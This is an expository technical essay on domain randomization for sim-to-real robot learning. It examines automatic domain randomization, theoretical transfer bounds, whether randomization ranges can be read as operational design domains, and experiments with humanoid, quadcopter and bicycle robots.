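A range obtained in this way describes how well the engineers know one robot. If the supplier weighed the inspection robot's body to the nearest 100 grams, the range for body mass would shrink to about that width, even if customers planned to load it with up to 5 kg. A range for intended use has to cover those loads as well. One entry can combine both purposes. In *SSR*, the added mass ranges from −2.0 to 12.5 kg. A load can't have negative mass, so the lower end presumably covers errors in the model, while the upper end might describe a payload.

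Another method is to fit the distribution to data from the real system. Vuong and colleagues write this as two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy on draws from $p_\phi$, where $\phi$ is the set of numbers that define the distribution, such as the mean and variance of each parameter. The outer search tries that policy on the real system and uses its score to choose a better $\phi$. They tested the method by transferring policies from one simulator to another, which stood in for the real system. Policies trained on the optimised distributions scored on average 102% higher for a simulated hopping robot and 80% higher for a simulated walking robot than policies trained on the initial distributions.

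The outer search selects distributions only for performance, so the chosen distribution need not contain the real system's mass or friction. It may work well for training but describe the robot poorly. Other methods compare simulated movements with recorded ones, which should bring the distribution closer to describing the robot. The data still reflect the conditions in which the engineers recorded them, so a distribution fitted on a dry laboratory floor contains no information about a wet one.

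### Automatic domain randomization

OpenAI's work on the Rubik's cube introduced a procedure called automatic domain randomization, in which a program widens the ranges during training. OpenAI's earlier project with the same hand had needed much manual tuning, with repeated trials on the robot to check each change. The new procedure worked as follows:

1. Each range begins as a single value, based on measurements from the physical robot. Its lower and upper boundaries coincide.
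2. The program picks one parameter at random, and then one of its two boundaries. It sets the parameter to exactly that boundary and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task in this simulated world, and the program records the number of successes. A success is one completed goal, such as turning a face of the cube, and an episode ends after 50 of them, or earlier if the hand drops the cube or runs out of time.
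4. Once the program has 240 results for one boundary, it averages them. If the average is 20 successes or more, it moves the boundary outward by a step of 0.02. If the average is 10 or fewer, it moves the boundary inward. Between 10 and 20, the boundary stays where it is.
5. The program discards these results and starts collecting new ones, and the cycle continues until training ends.

About half of the episodes tested boundaries in this way. In the rest, the program drew every parameter from its range. The policy learned from both kinds of episode.

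OpenAI's summary for general readers illustrates the procedure with the size of the cube, which is fixed at first and then varies over a widening range. The step of 0.02 applies to an internal number, which a formula converts into a physical quantity. For size, one step is a change of about 0.3%, or less than 0.2 mm on a cube 5.7 cm wide. For the cube's sliding friction, one step is a change of about 2%.

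A final range from this procedure provides some evidence of the policy's performance, because a boundary could move outward only after the policy had performed well enough there. A range that an engineer set before training provides no such evidence. Even if the engineer later tested the policy on a robot, readers can't learn the result from the two end points.

The evidence has limits for anyone relying on the range. The program moves a boundary one step beyond the value it has just tested, and may leave it there even if the policy then averages only 11 successes. Each test fixes one parameter at its limit, so the tests rarely include the worst combinations of parameters. The policy also keeps changing after each test. The threshold of 20 successes controls the difficulty of training, but a user of the hand might need 45 or care much more about how often it drops the cube. All the tests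 run in the simulator, although OpenAI also found that policies trained on wider automatic ranges did better on the real hand.

### What theory proves about the gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much a policy loses because its designers did not know which member of the simulated family was the real one. They define the gap as

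$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the real system, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ on that system over an episode of $H$ steps, and $V^{*}$ is the same quantity for the best policy for that system. The gap $V^{*} - V^{\pi}$ can be at most $H$. If the gap grows more slowly than $H$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

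The proofs assume that the real system belongs to the simulated family, that the simulator draws from the family uniformly, and that training finds the policy with the highest possible average. They also assume that a suitable policy can take the robot from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. The policy must remember what has happened so far in the episode, because otherwise it cannot keep the loss small in the worst case. Memory lets it use its first steps to find out which system it is controlling, for example from how far the robot's feet slip, and then act accordingly.

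For a family with $M$ members, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

If the episode becomes four times as long, this bound roughly doubles, so the bound on the loss per step roughly halves. When every two members of the family differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can tell them apart sooner, and the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, no policy can do much better than the first bound in general, because for any policy there is a family of $M$ systems, and a real system within it, for which the gap is at least of the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

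Actual ranges are continuous, so the family is infinite. Chen and colleagues then need a further assumption, that systems close to the real one give the policy nearly the same score. The bound becomes

$$O\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log (H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon\right)$$

The terms $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complex the family is, and $L$ measures how quickly the score changes between neighbouring systems. The denominator $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is the probability that a random draw lands within $\epsilon$ of the real system. Other things being equal, if the supplier doubled the width of the friction range, draws close to the customer's floor would become half as likely, and the main term would at least double. On this account, a range should be wide enough to include the real system, and any further width weakens the guarantee. If the smoothness assumption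 fails, the gap can be of the order of $H$, which leaves no guarantee.

These results are difficult to apply to the inspection robot. The real system belongs to the family only if the floor's friction is between 0.4 and 1.0 and the sagging battery, worn gears and bending rubber feet all behave as they do in some draw of $\xi$. No simulator reproduces these effects exactly, and the bounds do not cover a real system that lies even slightly outside the family. Pushes and noise are meant to address this problem, but the theorems do not establish that they succeed.

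The assumption about moving between states excludes permanent damage. A robot that falls and breaks a leg cannot return to walking, and Chen and colleagues show that the gap can again be on the order of $H$ when some states cannot be reached. The finite-family bound can also be too large to be useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a hundred simulated systems and a $D$ of a hundred time steps, the bound drops below $H$ only after ten billion time steps, or about three years of walking at a hundred time steps a second.

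Even a gap of zero would leave the site manager's question about the wet hall unanswered. The gap measures how much worse a policy performs than the best policy for the same floor, so it can be zero on a floor where no policy could keep the robot upright.

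## Whether a randomization range can be read as an operational design domain

Researchers who use domain randomization often describe the real world as one more sample from the simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on simulated images to locate objects on a table. They reasoned that if the simulator varied enough, the real world might seem to the network like "just another variation". Awal, Hetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the magnets that steer a particle beam, and wanted the real machine to appear as "another sample from the distribution". LeggedGym-Ex's *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide*, which documents a toolkit for training legged robots, states as fact that the real robot "falls somewhere within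 this training distribution".

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) gives the assumption as a formula. If $\phi_{\text{real}}$ stands for the parameters of the real world and $P_{DR}$ for the training distribution, the hypothesis underlying domain randomization is

$$P_{DR}(\phi_{\text{real}}) > 0$$

In words, the simulator could have drawn the real world. An operator could turn the assumption into a rule, and use the policy only where it holds. The range would then serve as the ODD. The argument for reading it this way has four premises:

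1. The range records what the engineers trained the policy for.
2. The policy is competent wherever they trained it.
3. Nobody should trust it anywhere else.
4. The parameters name conditions that people can recognise.

If all four were true, the inspection robot's supplier could state the operational design domain by printing the training table in the manual. Some researchers come close to asserting parts of this argument. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that a policy "will be able to perform" in a target environment if the randomization covers that environment's true dynamics. They class a target outside the covered set as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

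### Trained on and trained for

An ODD specifies the conditions in which a system is intended to operate. A randomization range can be read the same way only if the engineers chose its values with the intended use in mind, and they often choose them for other reasons.

The troubleshooting advice from LeggedGym-Ex is to widen the randomization ranges by 20 to 50% if a policy works in simulation but fails on the real robot, and to narrow them if training does not converge. Suppose the inspection robot stumbled on the supplier's own dry floor, and the engineers responded by widening its friction range by half, evenly at both ends, from 0.4–1.0 to 0.25–1.15. They would have done so only to fix the stumble, and nobody would have decided that customers may use the robot on floors with a friction of 0.25.

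Some methods, such as OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, let a program set the width of the range. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes choosing the bounds by hand as "inherently brittle" and compares it with a method that spreads the distribution as widely as possible while keeping the success rate above a set minimum. A width set this way doesn't reflect any decision about where the policy will be used. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, describe the basic idea of domain randomization as varying as much of the simulator as possible without fundamentally changing the task. An engineer who followed this literally would widen every range, regardless of the conditions at the customer's site.

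Researchers may even publish a range that they would not choose again. Yonezawa and colleagues took the vibration that their controller failed to remove as a sign that they had randomized too much. A reader who adopted their ranges as an ODD would be promising more about the controller than they did.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) separates the domain of an aircraft from the domains of its components. It first specifies the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, then allocates a domain to each component. A learned component may be given a larger domain than the aircraft's to make the component robust. In that case, someone who saw only the component's domain would overestimate the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly.

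A defender of the premise can reply that engineers can base ranges on the intended use, and that doing so is already good practice. In LeggedGym-Ex's workflow, engineers write down the expected terrain, payloads and disturbances, and whether surfaces will be dry, wet or dusty, before they set the ranges. Hawkins likewise notes that engineers can use an ODD to define their simulation environments. When a team works in this order, its ranges do reflect an intended use.

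If the ranges were chosen from a list of conditions written beforehand, that list is the ODD, or at least a draft of one, and a reader cannot recover it from the ranges. For example, the guide recommends friction from 0.4 to 0.8 for smooth indoor floors. These numbers could come from a survey of hospital corridors, or from a single laboratory floor measured at 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Some configurations do have ranges based on such a list, but a reader cannot tell which ones from the file.

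### Average success and success in every case

The claim that a policy is competent wherever engineers trained it runs into the training objective, which rewards a high average. Suppose that the inspection robot always falls when friction is below 0.46 and the payload is above 4.5 kg, and never falls otherwise. Each condition covers a tenth of its range, so under independent uniform draws both occur together in

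$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1% of training. Of 4,096 simulated robots, about 41 would be in that corner. The average success rate would be 99%, which most engineers would be pleased with.

Suppose a site's floor is permanently wet, with a friction of 0.43, and the robot always carries 4.8 kg. Both values are inside their ranges, and the hypothesis in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* also holds, because the simulator could have drawn this site. Yet the robot falls on every round. Carrying only the manager's 4 kg gas detector would keep the robot out of this low-friction, high-payload corner of the ranges, but adding a bracket and a spare battery weighing 0.7 kg would put it there.

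The defender's best reply is that a high average still limits how bad things can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average failure rate in training and $q$ the share of training draws that resemble a given site. The failures at that site contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the average, so

$$\text{failure rate at the site} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and a site's floors all have friction above 0.7, with payloads that vary over the full range, half of the training draws resemble the site, so its failure rate is at most 2%. For the wet site with full loads, $q$ is 1% and the limit is 100%. The average therefore gives a useful limit to a customer whose site resembles much of the training, but not to one with unusual conditions. Even the useful limit holds only in the simulator, and only if conditions at the site are distributed as they were in training. The configuration includes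 neither $\varepsilon$ nor the location of the failures.

The defender could also change the objective. Engineers can train for the worst case in the range instead of the average:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\xi} \; J(\theta, \xi)$$

where $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the expected return in the single world $\xi$. A high minimum would come much closer to supporting the premise. It has a price, since the policy must suit the most difficult world in the range and may become slow and cautious everywhere else. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, wide randomization can have this effect even with the ordinary objective, so that the policy behaves conservatively on the nominal robot. In any case, the two end points of a range do not reveal which objective the engineers used.

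Theory also offers little support for reading a randomization range as an operational design domain. Chen and colleagues bound the loss from transfer only under strong assumptions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), on balancing a pole on a moving cart, adds that all the bounds known to its authors require, at a minimum, a finite set of possible actions. Those bounds therefore don't cover a walking policy that chooses joint angles on a continuous scale.

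The remaining option is testing. Yonezawa and colleagues tested their controller at all 256 combinations of minimum and maximum parameter values, and its mean error was about 56% higher than with randomly drawn values.

### Separate ranges and joint conditions

A list of ranges describes a box. Mehta and colleagues define a randomization range this way, with one closed interval for each parameter and a uniform draw from each. With two parameters the box is a rectangle, and with ten it has 1,024 corners. An ODD can have any shape, because the permitted value of one condition can depend on another.

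Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work, which they draw as an irregular hexagon. For take-off, they give speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Together these ranges would form a rectangle, but the take-off domain is a smaller, irregular pentagon because the aircraft is not meant to operate in some of the rectangle's corners. They call these infeasible corner cases and put them outside the ODD.

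Boxes with many dimensions also behave in ways that a table of ranges hides. Suppose a configuration has ten parameters, and a cautious supplier declares only the middle 90% of each range. This looks like a small trim, but the trimmed box contains only

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or 35% of the training draws. The other 65% have at least one parameter near an end of its range. Few of them have several. About 39% of all draws have exactly one such value, 19% have two, and only 7% have three or more. The policy therefore gets plenty of practice in worlds that are odd in one respect, and little in worlds that are odd in many.

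Unusual conditions tend to occur together in real use. On a freezing morning at an unheated plant, the motors are weaker, the grease in the joints stiffens, and condensation makes the floor slippery. If each of these falls in the worst tenth of its range, training that samples each range independently will combine all three in about one episode in a thousand, while at the plant they might occur together on every cold day.

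Even a customer who knew how often each condition occurred would need to know how often they occur together. For example, the hall floor might be slippery on 20% of the robot's rounds, and the robot might carry more than 4.5 kg on 20% of them. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide on 4% of rounds, and the robot in the earlier example falls on those. If the manager sends the heavy gas detector out only on cleaning evenings, to check for fumes, they coincide on 20%. If the manager never sends it out on those evenings, the conditions never coincide and the robot doesn't fall.

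The impossible combinations in a box can also harm the policy itself. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible or strongly inconsistent combinations can teach a policy "the wrong invariances", meaning that it learns to ignore differences it should respond to.

There is a good reply to all this, which is that the supplier can keep the box and cut pieces off it. With friction $\mu$ and payload $m$, Shakeri's notation allows:

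$$(0.4 \le \mu \le 1.0) \wedge (0 \le m \le 5) \wedge \neg(\mu < 0.46 \wedge m > 4.5)$$

The last clause removes the corner where the robot falls, which is only 1% of the box, but tests are needed to find that corner.

Engineers could instead draw the parameters jointly, so that training favours realistic combinations. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on heating and cooling buildings, does something like this for 25 simulator parameters. The distribution is a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution, and it changes as the policy improves. This may well suit training better than a box of fixed ranges, but it is less suitable for a manual, because the description of the conditions the policy was trained on is now inside a network that nobody can read.

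### Outside the range

The premise that nobody should trust the policy outside its randomization range seems too strong at first. Somebody chose the range's end points, and a robot that walks well at a friction of 1.0 is unlikely to collapse at 1.01. Danesh and colleagues offer a proposition that the policy's expected return outside the range differs from its return inside by at least an amount proportional to the distance between the parameters. But that difference can be an improvement, since a policy trained only with payloads between 2 and 5 kg might do better with no payload.

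The defender can answer that the premise is about when to trust the policy and does not imply that the policy will fail outside the range. The policy was not trained beyond the end point, so an operator should stay inside the range until someone supplies other evidence. Similarly, excluding a condition from an ODD does not imply that the system will fail in it. This answer is sound for parameters that the engineers varied.

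Reading a randomization range as an operational design domain fails for parameters that nobody varied in training, such as the slope of the inspection robot's floor. The supplier's table has a row for floor shape, but many configurations would not, because a simulator's floor is typically flat by default and an engineer who doesn't change it doesn't record it. The policy is still restricted to level floors, because floor slope in effect has a range of zero width.

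An unwritten restriction of this kind can undermine the ranges that are written. On a ramp, a walking robot uses up some of its grip merely to avoid sliding. At an angle $\alpha$, the grip left for braking on the way down, as a fraction of the robot's weight, is

$$\mu \cos\alpha - \sin\alpha$$

On a 10° ramp with a friction of 0.4, the robot has only as much grip for braking as it would have on a level floor with a friction of 0.22, which is far below anything in its training. Yet a technician who measured the ramp's surface would get 0.4, which is within the table's permitted range. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty data" for cases like this, which lie inside the domain according to its stated parameters but would lie outside it if the missing parameter were included.

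Shakeri makes the permissive assumption that an ODD allows whatever it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that ASAM's format also offers a restrictive mode, which excludes anything not specified, and that an ODD's writer can choose either mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. A randomization configuration has no such setting, and neither mode would suit it, because the restrictive mode would limit the inspection robot to floors with a slope of exactly zero, which do not exist, and the permissive mode would allow it to climb stairs.

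Conditions are also left out of the randomization for different reasons, which a configuration file does not distinguish. Tobin and colleagues fixed the height of their simulated table because a single uncalibrated camera had to estimate the objects' positions. A real table of another height would presumably spoil the estimates, so the fixed height limits where the network can be used. They also put no clutter on the simulated floor, but the network worked well with cables on the real one. In LeggedGym-Ex, variation in the bounciness of the floor is off by default because most floors hardly bounce, and the guide advises switching it on for gym floors and trampolines. The guide also advises against varying the friction and damping of the joints in the Genesis simulator because it slows the simulation considerably, so leaving them out has no bearing on where the robot can walk.

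The defender's remaining option is to take a list of conditions from outside the project, such as ISO's, and go through each entry. ASAM requires a complete ODD to classify every attribute on the chosen list as inside or outside. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, build this requirement into a template. Their entry for the direction of traffic has no default value, so anyone who writes an ODD from the template must choose left or right. A template for walking robots could treat floor slope the same way. The engineer would then have to decide which slopes the ODD includes, because the randomization configuration does not cover slope.

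### Conditions that people can recognise

Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) requires an ODD to be understandable to someone who did not help develop the vehicle. The last premise assumes that simulator parameters meet this standard.

Some randomized parameters are easier to check on site than others. Anyone can weigh a payload, but friction is harder to judge. LeggedGym-Ex gives typical values of 0.8 to 1.0 for rubber on concrete, 0.6 to 0.8 for rubber on wood and about 0.2 for polished floors. These values help a reader picture a range, but they are not reliable enough for deciding whether a particular floor falls within it. The guide's recommended range for "indoor smooth floors" starts at 0.4, so it excludes the guide's own value for polished floors, which a manager would surely call indoor and smooth.

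The friction coefficient also depends on both the hall's floor and the foot touching it, so it can't be specified for the hall alone. It may change as the foot's rubber wears.

For road vehicles, Connected Places Catapult favours plain labels backed by technical definitions, such as "bright sunlight" for a stated range of luminance. The supplier could likewise define "wet sealed concrete" as a range of friction values, measured with the robot's own type of foot at a stated degree of wear. The manager would read the label, and a technician could check the friction value. With some work, the premise can be made true for friction, payload and slope.

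Pushes and noise are different because they stand in for errors in the simulator and don't correspond to any place. Tobin and colleagues gave their simulated tables random colours, gradients and chequered patterns, and remark that physically plausible textures were unnecessary. These textures therefore shouldn't be read as a list of tables approved for use. Connected Places Catapult also proposes that the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to them. A motorway feature whose ODD excluded being overtaken would fail this test, because another driver could overtake at any moment. An entry that permitted "pushes up to 0.5 m/s" would also fail, because no manager knows in advance how hard somebody will bump into the robot.

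The defender could still translate the simulated changes in speed into a condition on the hall. If the inspection robot weighs 30 kg, changing its speed suddenly by 0.5 m/s takes as much momentum as a 15 kg trolley would deliver by rolling into it at 1 m/s and stopping dead. The supplier could sensibly declare that the robot withstands such a trolley, and the manager could keep heavier ones out of the hall. But the supplier would have to test the robot with a trolley first, because the simulator changed the speed of the whole body at once, whereas a trolley strikes one leg.

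### A candidate and part of the evidence

A randomization range is a candidate for an ODD because it gives numerical limits for the conditions that engineers varied, which many manuals lack. A reviewer can also use it as part of the evidence for a declared ODD, by comparing the two and asking about any claim that the training did not cover. For example, if the supplier declares ramps of up to 5° but the simulated floor was always level, the supplier needs another reason to think the robot can handle ramps.

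A randomization range can be written in the same file format as an ODD. Skoglund and colleagues write their ODDs in a configuration language developed by Apple, and one line of their template limits traffic lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Out of context, that line could pass for a randomization range. It differs from one in the information recorded with it. Following an automotive safety standard, Skoglund and colleagues want each requirement to have an identifier, a status, a scope and an owner, and each change to have a recorded reason and an approval.

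For the inspection robot, someone with the authority would have to state that the supplier intends this version of the policy for these conditions, and remove the entries included only to help training. The supplier would have to set a requirement, such as at most one fall in a thousand rounds, and show that the robot meets it throughout the declared conditions, including combinations of extreme values. It would also need to exclude the combinations where the robot fails, and decide how to treat slopes, stairs, cables and everything else that the simulator held fixed or left out. Each remaining number would need a label that the manager understands and a method of measurement. If the floor of the wet hall then had a measured friction of 0.5, the manager could look up whether a robot carrying 4 kg may cross it.

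## How policies perform inside and outside their training ranges

If the end points of a randomization range marked the limits of a policy's competence, the policy would succeed throughout the range and do worse beyond it. Engineers can check this in a simulator by choosing parameter values and counting how often the policy fails. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguished interpolation, which tests a policy in environments with parameters similar to those used in training, from extrapolation, which tests it in environments with different parameters. At the time, researchers commonly trained and evaluated a policy in one fixed environment, and had no common testbed for either kind of test. According to *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reality gap would probably force policies to extrapolate in practice,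 for example to a different object mass. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) re-examined randomization in a case study of four-legged walking.

Three experiments from 2026 go further than comparing worlds inside one simulator. All three include physical robots, and one tests changes that no randomized parameter describes, such as a floor that gives way underfoot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* used TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, used a quadcopter that weighs 44 g. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* used a machine that balances on two wheels and steers itself down a mountain-bike trail. The engineers varied these quantities, among others:

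| Quantity | Humanoid | Quadcopter | Bicycle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±40% for each link | ±10% | ±10% |
| Centre of mass | ±3 cm | ±1 cm | ±3 cm |
| Ground friction | ±40% of default | – | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Motors | Torque constant ±20% | Thrust and motor dynamics ±20% | – |
| Pushes | Up to 0.5 m/s | – | Up to 0.6 m/s |

A dash marks a quantity that the engineers did not list among those they varied.

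### Failures inside the range

The humanoid's engineers trained a policy with ordinary domain randomization and then tested it in the same simulator with the same ranges. They commanded 2,048 simulated robots to walk forward at 0.4 m/s for 20 seconds, and 1,928 (94.1%) succeeded while 120 failed. This contradicts the premise that a policy is competent wherever engineers trained it, even under the easiest conditions, with no hardware involved. The figures do not show whether the failures were scattered across the parameter ranges or concentrated in one part of them.

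In another simulated test, the engineers ran three separately trained policies in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and commanded a faster walk of 0.8 m/s. The policies averaged 0.42 m/s with nominal motors and joints, and 0.17 m/s, about a fifth of the commanded speed, with joint damping and friction at the limits of their randomization ranges. Whether this counts as failure depends on the requirement. It might be acceptable if the supplier promised only that the robot would stay upright, but not if the customer needed it to finish an inspection round on time.

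### Beyond the end points

To test the robots outside their training, the engineers also widened the ranges by about 10%, so that a link's mass could be 56 to 144% of nominal instead of 60 to 140%. The success rate fell to 89.5%, or 1,832 of 2,048 robots.

However, many of the worlds in this test were still inside the old ranges. Six ranges, including those for mass, delay and pushes, grew by a tenth. If the simulator drew each value uniformly and independently, the chance that all six stayed within the old limits was

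$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^6 \approx 0.56$$

If this 56% of robots failed as often as before, in 5.9% of cases, the other 44%, which had at least one value outside the trained range, must have failed in about 17% of cases to bring the total to 10.5%. On this estimate, five out of six of the robots outside the range still succeeded. The estimate leaves out friction, for which the published ranges conflict. The text gives 70 to 130% of nominal, which would be narrower than in training, while a table gives 0.4 to 1.85.

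The same experiment included a policy that had hardly any ranges. Its engineers started from the observation that an error in a simulator parameter acts like an extra torque at the joints. If a real leg is heavier than the simulated one, for example, it moves as though something were holding the simulated leg back. The equations of motion can then keep their nominal values and collect all the randomization in one additional term:

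$$\tau_{\text{nominal}} = \tau_{\text{policy}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s, p)$$

The left side is the torque that the nominal model requires for a given movement, including the effects of inertia, gravity and ground contact. On the right, $\tau_{\text{policy}}$ is the torque the policy commands, and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ is the torque that would have the same effect in robot state $s$ as drawing the parameters $p$. But real gears flex and stick in ways that no draw of $p$ reproduces.

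The engineers therefore dropped the randomization ranges for friction, mass and everything else except delay. Instead, a small neural network took the robot's state as input and added up to 50 newton-metres of torque at the joints and up to 80 newtons of force on the body. The engineers randomized the network's weights for every episode. OpenAI had used random networks for a similar purpose with its robot hand. Only half of the simulated robots received these disturbances, because the policy also had to learn a proper gait.

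This policy succeeded in 99.7% of trials with the original ranges and 98.4% with the widened ones. It did better with varied masses and floor friction than the policy trained with that variation, even though treating its randomization ranges as an operational design domain would restrict it to nominal masses and friction.

Some changes have no randomization range because the simulator had no parameter for them during training. In MuJoCo, the engineers attached a spring to every joint and again commanded 0.8 m/s. Two of the three policies with ordinary randomization collapsed, and the third made no progress. The policies trained with random torques averaged 0.36 m/s, less than half the commanded speed. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three ordinary policies fell within six seconds, while the three trained with random torques kept walking for the full minute.

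All these results come from simulation. On the real TOCABI, policies from both methods followed speed commands about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The engineers then gave the robot different feet, which added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries on its body, and had it walk over a gym mat 6 cm thick. All three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell, while all three trained with random torques crossed the mat. This agrees with the simulated ranking, but three policies per method are too few to estimate a failure rate. We also cannot tell from the test whether the mat, feet or batteries caused the falls, because they all changed together. A reader could not have predicted the falls from the training ranges, since none of them describes how far a floor yields underfoot.

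### Wider ranges and ordinary performance

A cautious supplier might respond to such failures by widening every range. The humanoid's engineers tried three widths, and compared how closely the resulting policies followed a commanded forward speed:

| Ranges | Link mass (multiple of nominal) | Torque constant | Delay | Forward-speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 0 to 5 ms | 0.3452 m/s |
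| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 0 to 10 ms | 0.2013 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 0 to 15 ms | 0.2651 m/s |

The wide ranges increased the error by about a third compared with the reference ranges, and the narrow ones increased it by about 70%. Sideways and turning speeds hardly differed. The engineers attribute the larger error with wide ranges to conservative behaviour in ordinary conditions. They trained in one simulator and apparently measured these errors in another. The narrow ranges stay close to nominal conditions, so they may not have covered the differences between the two simulators, which could explain their larger error.

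The order of the three errors is probably more reliable than their size. The reference error of 0.20 m/s matches the one reported for nominal conditions in MuJoCo at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. But the policies averaged 0.42 m/s in what seems to be the same situation, and an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s is hard to reconcile with that error. The comparison also changed all the ranges together, so it does not show which was too wide. It measured accuracy in ordinary conditions, so a customer with an unusual site might still prefer the wide ranges.

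Gräfe and colleagues found the same trade-off on hardware. They first identified their quadcopter carefully. They measured motor speeds in flight with an infrared sensor, measured thrust on a test bench, and adjusted the moments of inertia until simulated flights matched recorded ones. They then trained controllers with the ranges in the first table, with moments of inertia also varying by 20%, and with the same ranges multiplied by 0, 0.5 and 1.5. In a hover test of about six seconds, the real quadcopter's average distance from its target was:

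| Width of the ranges | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 285 mm |
| Half | 100 mm |
| Full | 43 mm |
| One and a half times | 71 mm |

The quadcopter flew level and stably even without randomization. Randomization was therefore not needed to keep it in the air when the model was accurate, but it made the hovering more accurate. Without randomization, most of the error was vertical, which Gräfe and colleagues attribute to small mistakes in the modelled mass and thrust. They suggest that a constant correction to the motor commands might remove this error instead. With the widest ranges, the quadcopter drifted further from its target than with the full ones, and its motor commands varied nearly three times as much. Retuning the reward for each width might have narrowed these differences, but Gräfe and colleagues did not do so. The firmware's conventional controller,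 which needs no training, hovered within 28 mm of the target.

The hover test shows how the width of a range affects flight in ordinary conditions, but it does not test the end points, because the real quadcopter's mass stayed the same. The published measurements show that a user could easily take the quadcopter outside the ranges without noticing. Removing the propeller guards reduces the mass from 44 to 40 g, or 9%, which is within the 10% range, but it reduces the moments of inertia by between a third and a half, far outside the 20% range. A user who only weighed the quadcopter would wrongly conclude that the training had covered this change. Gräfe and colleagues advise users to identify the moments of inertia again after modifying the quadcopter.

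If buyers read randomization ranges as operational design domains, suppliers would have an incentive to widen them, since editing a few numbers and retraining could make a robot appear more capable. Because of this trade-off, the new policy might walk worse on the floors that most customers have.

### From simulation to hardware

A good score in simulation is also weak evidence about hardware, partly for a statistical reason. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best score a policy can reach on $n$ randomly drawn worlds with the best it could reach on average over all worlds. They show that the first is, on average, at least as high as the second:

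$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

Here $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is the policy's average return over the $n$ worlds. The bias arises because training fits the policy to the particular worlds sampled. Suppose half of all floors are slippery and an engineer can choose between two gaits. One scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on the others, and the other does the reverse, so each averages 0.5 over all floors. If the engineer samples only two floors, half the time they are the same kind and the matching gait scores 1. Otherwise both gaits score 0.5. The best score therefore averages 0.75. With four floors it averages 0.69, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of floors grows.

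Large-scale training should make this bias small. The bicycle robot's engineers, for example, drew one friction value for each of 4,096 simulated robots. But the inequality applies only to worlds from the training distribution, so more draws do not help with a real machine that differs from every world in that distribution.

The bicycle robot's engineers trained one policy with randomization and sensor noise and another with neither. They tested both in simulation on trails at five levels of difficulty, with 4,000 simulated robots per level and randomization switched off. The policy trained with randomization survived in 94% of runs on the easiest level and 78% on the hardest. The other policy survived in 95% and 88%, so a buyer comparing simulated results would have chosen it. On the real machine, however, policies trained without randomization made the robot vibrate strongly and fall at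 once. The engineers do not report how many times they tried this. Because they removed randomization and noise together, it is unclear which of the two had prevented the vibrations. Each simulated figure also comes from a single training run.

Even with randomization, simulated success rates overstated real performance. A different policy drove the bicycle robot through an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a 1.2-metre gap and a landing on a staircase, succeeding in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 consecutive real ones. Ten runs are few, but if the real success rate had been 99%, two or more failures would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time. During development, the engineers also found that approaching the gap too slowly made the rear wheel strike the front edge of the stairs. This had no serious consequences in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims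 and even carbon frames.

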